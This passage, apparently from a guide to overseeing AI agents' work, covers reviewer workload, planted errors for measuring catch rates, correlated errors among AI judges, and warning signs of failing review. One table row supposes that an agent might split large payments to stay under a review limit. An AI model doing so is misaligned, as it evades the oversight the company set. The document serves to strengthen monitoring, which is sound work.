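Too much work can also lower the catch rate. According to Reid and colleagues, one failure that concerns AI safety researchers is oversight that becomes saturated before people can intervene. Suppose output volume grows by 20% and the company keeps its samples at the same size. The reviewers then need 146 hours a week. If they still have 130, the backlog grows by 16 hours a week, and after two months new items wait about a week for review. Managers may press the reviewers to go faster, and the records would then show the shrinking backlog but not the additional missed errors.

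Halving the review time for each of the 100 costliest outputs would save about eight hours a week. If that cut the catch rate from 70% to 40%, the company would lose another $90,000. When reviewers are short of time, the company should stop reviewing the lowest-ranked outputs and spend as long as before on each of the others.

### Checking reviewers with planted errors

A company can't calculate a catch rate from its review records alone, because the records don't include the errors that reviewers missed. It can measure the rate by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers find. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

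1. Collect real errors that the agents have made, including some that reviewers missed and customers or accountants found later.
2. Put these errors into copies of ordinary outputs, and mix the copies into the queue so that reviewers can't recognise them.
3. Make sure that software removes every planted item after review, so that no false payment or faulty code can go through.
4. Divide the number found by the number planted, separately for each tier and each serious type of error.
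5. Tell reviewers about the errors they missed soon afterwards.

Planting 20 errors a week would take about three hours of review time and cost $300. If reviewers found 14 of the first 20, the observed catch rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If they had found 70 of 100 after five weeks, the range would narrow to 60% to 78%. The company should therefore combine several weeks of results before it changes a tier or judges an individual reviewer.

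The choice of errors matters as much as the number. If the company plants only errors that reviewers have caught before, it will overestimate the catch rate.

Planted errors also make defects more common, which may make reviewers more alert. In a sample of 150 unflagged outputs with about two real defects, 20 planted ones would raise the defect rate roughly tenfold. Reviewers might then catch a larger share of defects than usual, and the result would overstate their normal catch rate. This problem goes away if the company plants errors every week, because the heightened alertness becomes normal.

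Some of the test items should be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score if every item contained a planted error. Lonkar recommends recording four outcomes of a review: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes something that was right, or refers an unclear case to someone else.

The tests also help a company interpret its defect counts. If reviewers used to find 30 defects a week and now find 15, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may be missing more. If they still find 70% of planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If they now find only 35%, the agent's defect rate may not have changed.

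### When the same fault affects many outputs

One model often produces all of a company's outputs of a given type, so a single fault can affect many of them at once, which makes it easy to find. If a model update causes an agent to misread dates in 10% of the 8,000 low-stakes outputs, reviewers will almost certainly find an example in a sample of 150. Engineers can then search all the week's outputs for the same mistake and correct the cause, so one review may prevent hundreds of errors.

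Random sampling takes much longer to reveal a narrow fault than a widespread one. If the agent gets the date wrong only on invoices from one country, and those invoices make up one in 1,000 outputs, a weekly sample of 100 outputs has about a 10% chance of including one. Reviewing a few outputs from every country, customer type and task would find such a fault sooner than a random sample of the same size.

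Shared faults also make bad weeks far worse. In the example, the 100 costliest outputs contain an average of three defects a week. Suppose instead that a single fault spoils 30 of them in one week out of ten. If reviewers catch 70% of the defects, nine get through and cost $900,000. If reviewers don't recognise that kind of fault, all 30 may get through and cost $3 million. The average defect rate is the same whether defects come steadily or in clusters, so the break-even rule doesn't reflect this risk. A cap on how many such outputs can take effect in a day would limit the damage.

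### When the reviewers share the fault

Companies increasingly use a second AI model to check the first. This is cheap, but the two checks may fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation, ρ, of 0.21, where 0 would mean that they erred independently and 1 that they always erred together. They estimate the number of independent judges that n judges are worth as

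n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For ten judges, this comes to about 3.5. If all ten approve an output, the company has much less evidence than ten independent approvals would provide.

More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have this correlation, the second would catch about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

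These figures may be somewhat too high. The frontier judges made few apparent errors on the 400 pairs of answers, and some of those may be mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, which would make all good judges appear wrong on the same pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the key barely changed their results for the ten weaker judges, but such errors would matter more for judges that are nearly always right.

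The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to get the second model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models with the same developer or underlying design. Hossain and colleagues, however, found about the same correlation between frontier judges from different companies as between three Gemini models. Using a different type of software may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built for making decisions and finds that the two kinds make many of the same errors, so passing cases from one to the other brings only small gains.

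Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. Six frontier judges were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding five weaker judges raised this to 3.8. The majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached alone. On a second set of comparisons, where all the judges did worse, adding the weaker judges raised the majority vote's accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%, and the mixed group did best.

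Tests with easy cases can hide a shared fault completely. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six AI judges two responses scored on five criteria. The judges could name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise they had to report that the rules didn't decide between the two, and the instructions banned choosing the response that won on more criteria.

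All six judges were right on every case with a clear winner or an exact tie. When each response was better on some criteria, they wrongly named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. In 577 of these choices, a judge picked the same response after the researchers swapped the order of the two, and all 577 followed the banned majority rule. Models with step-by-step reasoning turned on almost never made this mistake on a similar test, so it may be easy to avoid. But a company that tested the six judges only on clear winners and exact ties would have missed it.

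Hossain and colleagues recommend checking AI judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to measure the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. For a company, the most useful examples are its own agent's past errors. An AI reviewer may catch 70% of errors in general but far fewer of those made by a model much like itself. The company should also test the AI reviewer on errors that people missed, since the share it catches determines what it adds as a second check.

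Even a weak second check can be worthwhile for the costliest outputs. If an AI reviewer caught only 30% of the errors that people missed in the 100 costliest outputs, it would prevent $27,000 in losses a week. But the company should not remove the human reviewer just because the two AI models agree. For a large payment, a fixed program that compares the bank account with the supplier's file, or a phone call to the supplier, is less likely than another AI model to repeat a language model's mistake.

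### Signs that the scheme is failing

A company can watch for the following signs every week. The numbers come from the illustrative example.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find five or more defects in the sample of 150 unflagged $600 outputs | The agent or its work has changed | Review the whole group, and restore the old model if the trouble began with an update |
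| The 380 flagged outputs yield fewer than about 10 defects a week, instead of the usual 27 | The screening score no longer finds defects, or reviewers are missing them | Check the catch rate with planted errors, and if it is unchanged, stop reviewing by score until the score works again |
| Reviewers find a smaller share of planted errors | They are tired, rushed or poorly trained | Remove the least valuable reviews from the queue, and have someone recheck recent high-consequence approvals |
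| Approvals get faster, and fewer have comments | Reviewers may be approving without reading | Plant more errors before drawing a conclusion, since the outputs may simply have improved |
| A "cheap" output causes a large loss | Someone has misjudged its consequence | Search the whole class for similar outputs and move them to a higher tier |
| Many payments fall just below the review limit | Somebody, or an agent, is splitting large payments | Apply the limit to the total for each supplier |
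| The AI reviewer almost never disagrees with the agent | The two may share the same errors | Test the reviewer on the agent's past mistakes, and add a different kind of check |
| The backlog grows for several weeks | The agents produce more than people can review | Add reviewers or slow the agents down, and keep unapproved actions blocked |

Reviewing the flagged outputs roughly breaks even when reviewers find 10 defects a week. If they catch 70% of defects, finding 10 implies that about 3.8% of the 380 outputs are defective, and a $15 review then averts about $16 in losses on average. Finding fewer than 10 in one week could be chance, but several such weeks in a row are unlikely to be.

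Some of these responses need more hours than the company has. If the first alarm in the table goes off, reviewing the rest of the 1,520 outputs takes another 228 hours, while the whole plan normally takes only 130. The company should decide in advance which work its agents will stop doing in such a week. Otherwise, the outputs will wait in a queue that nobody can clear or go out unread when they are most likely to be wrong.
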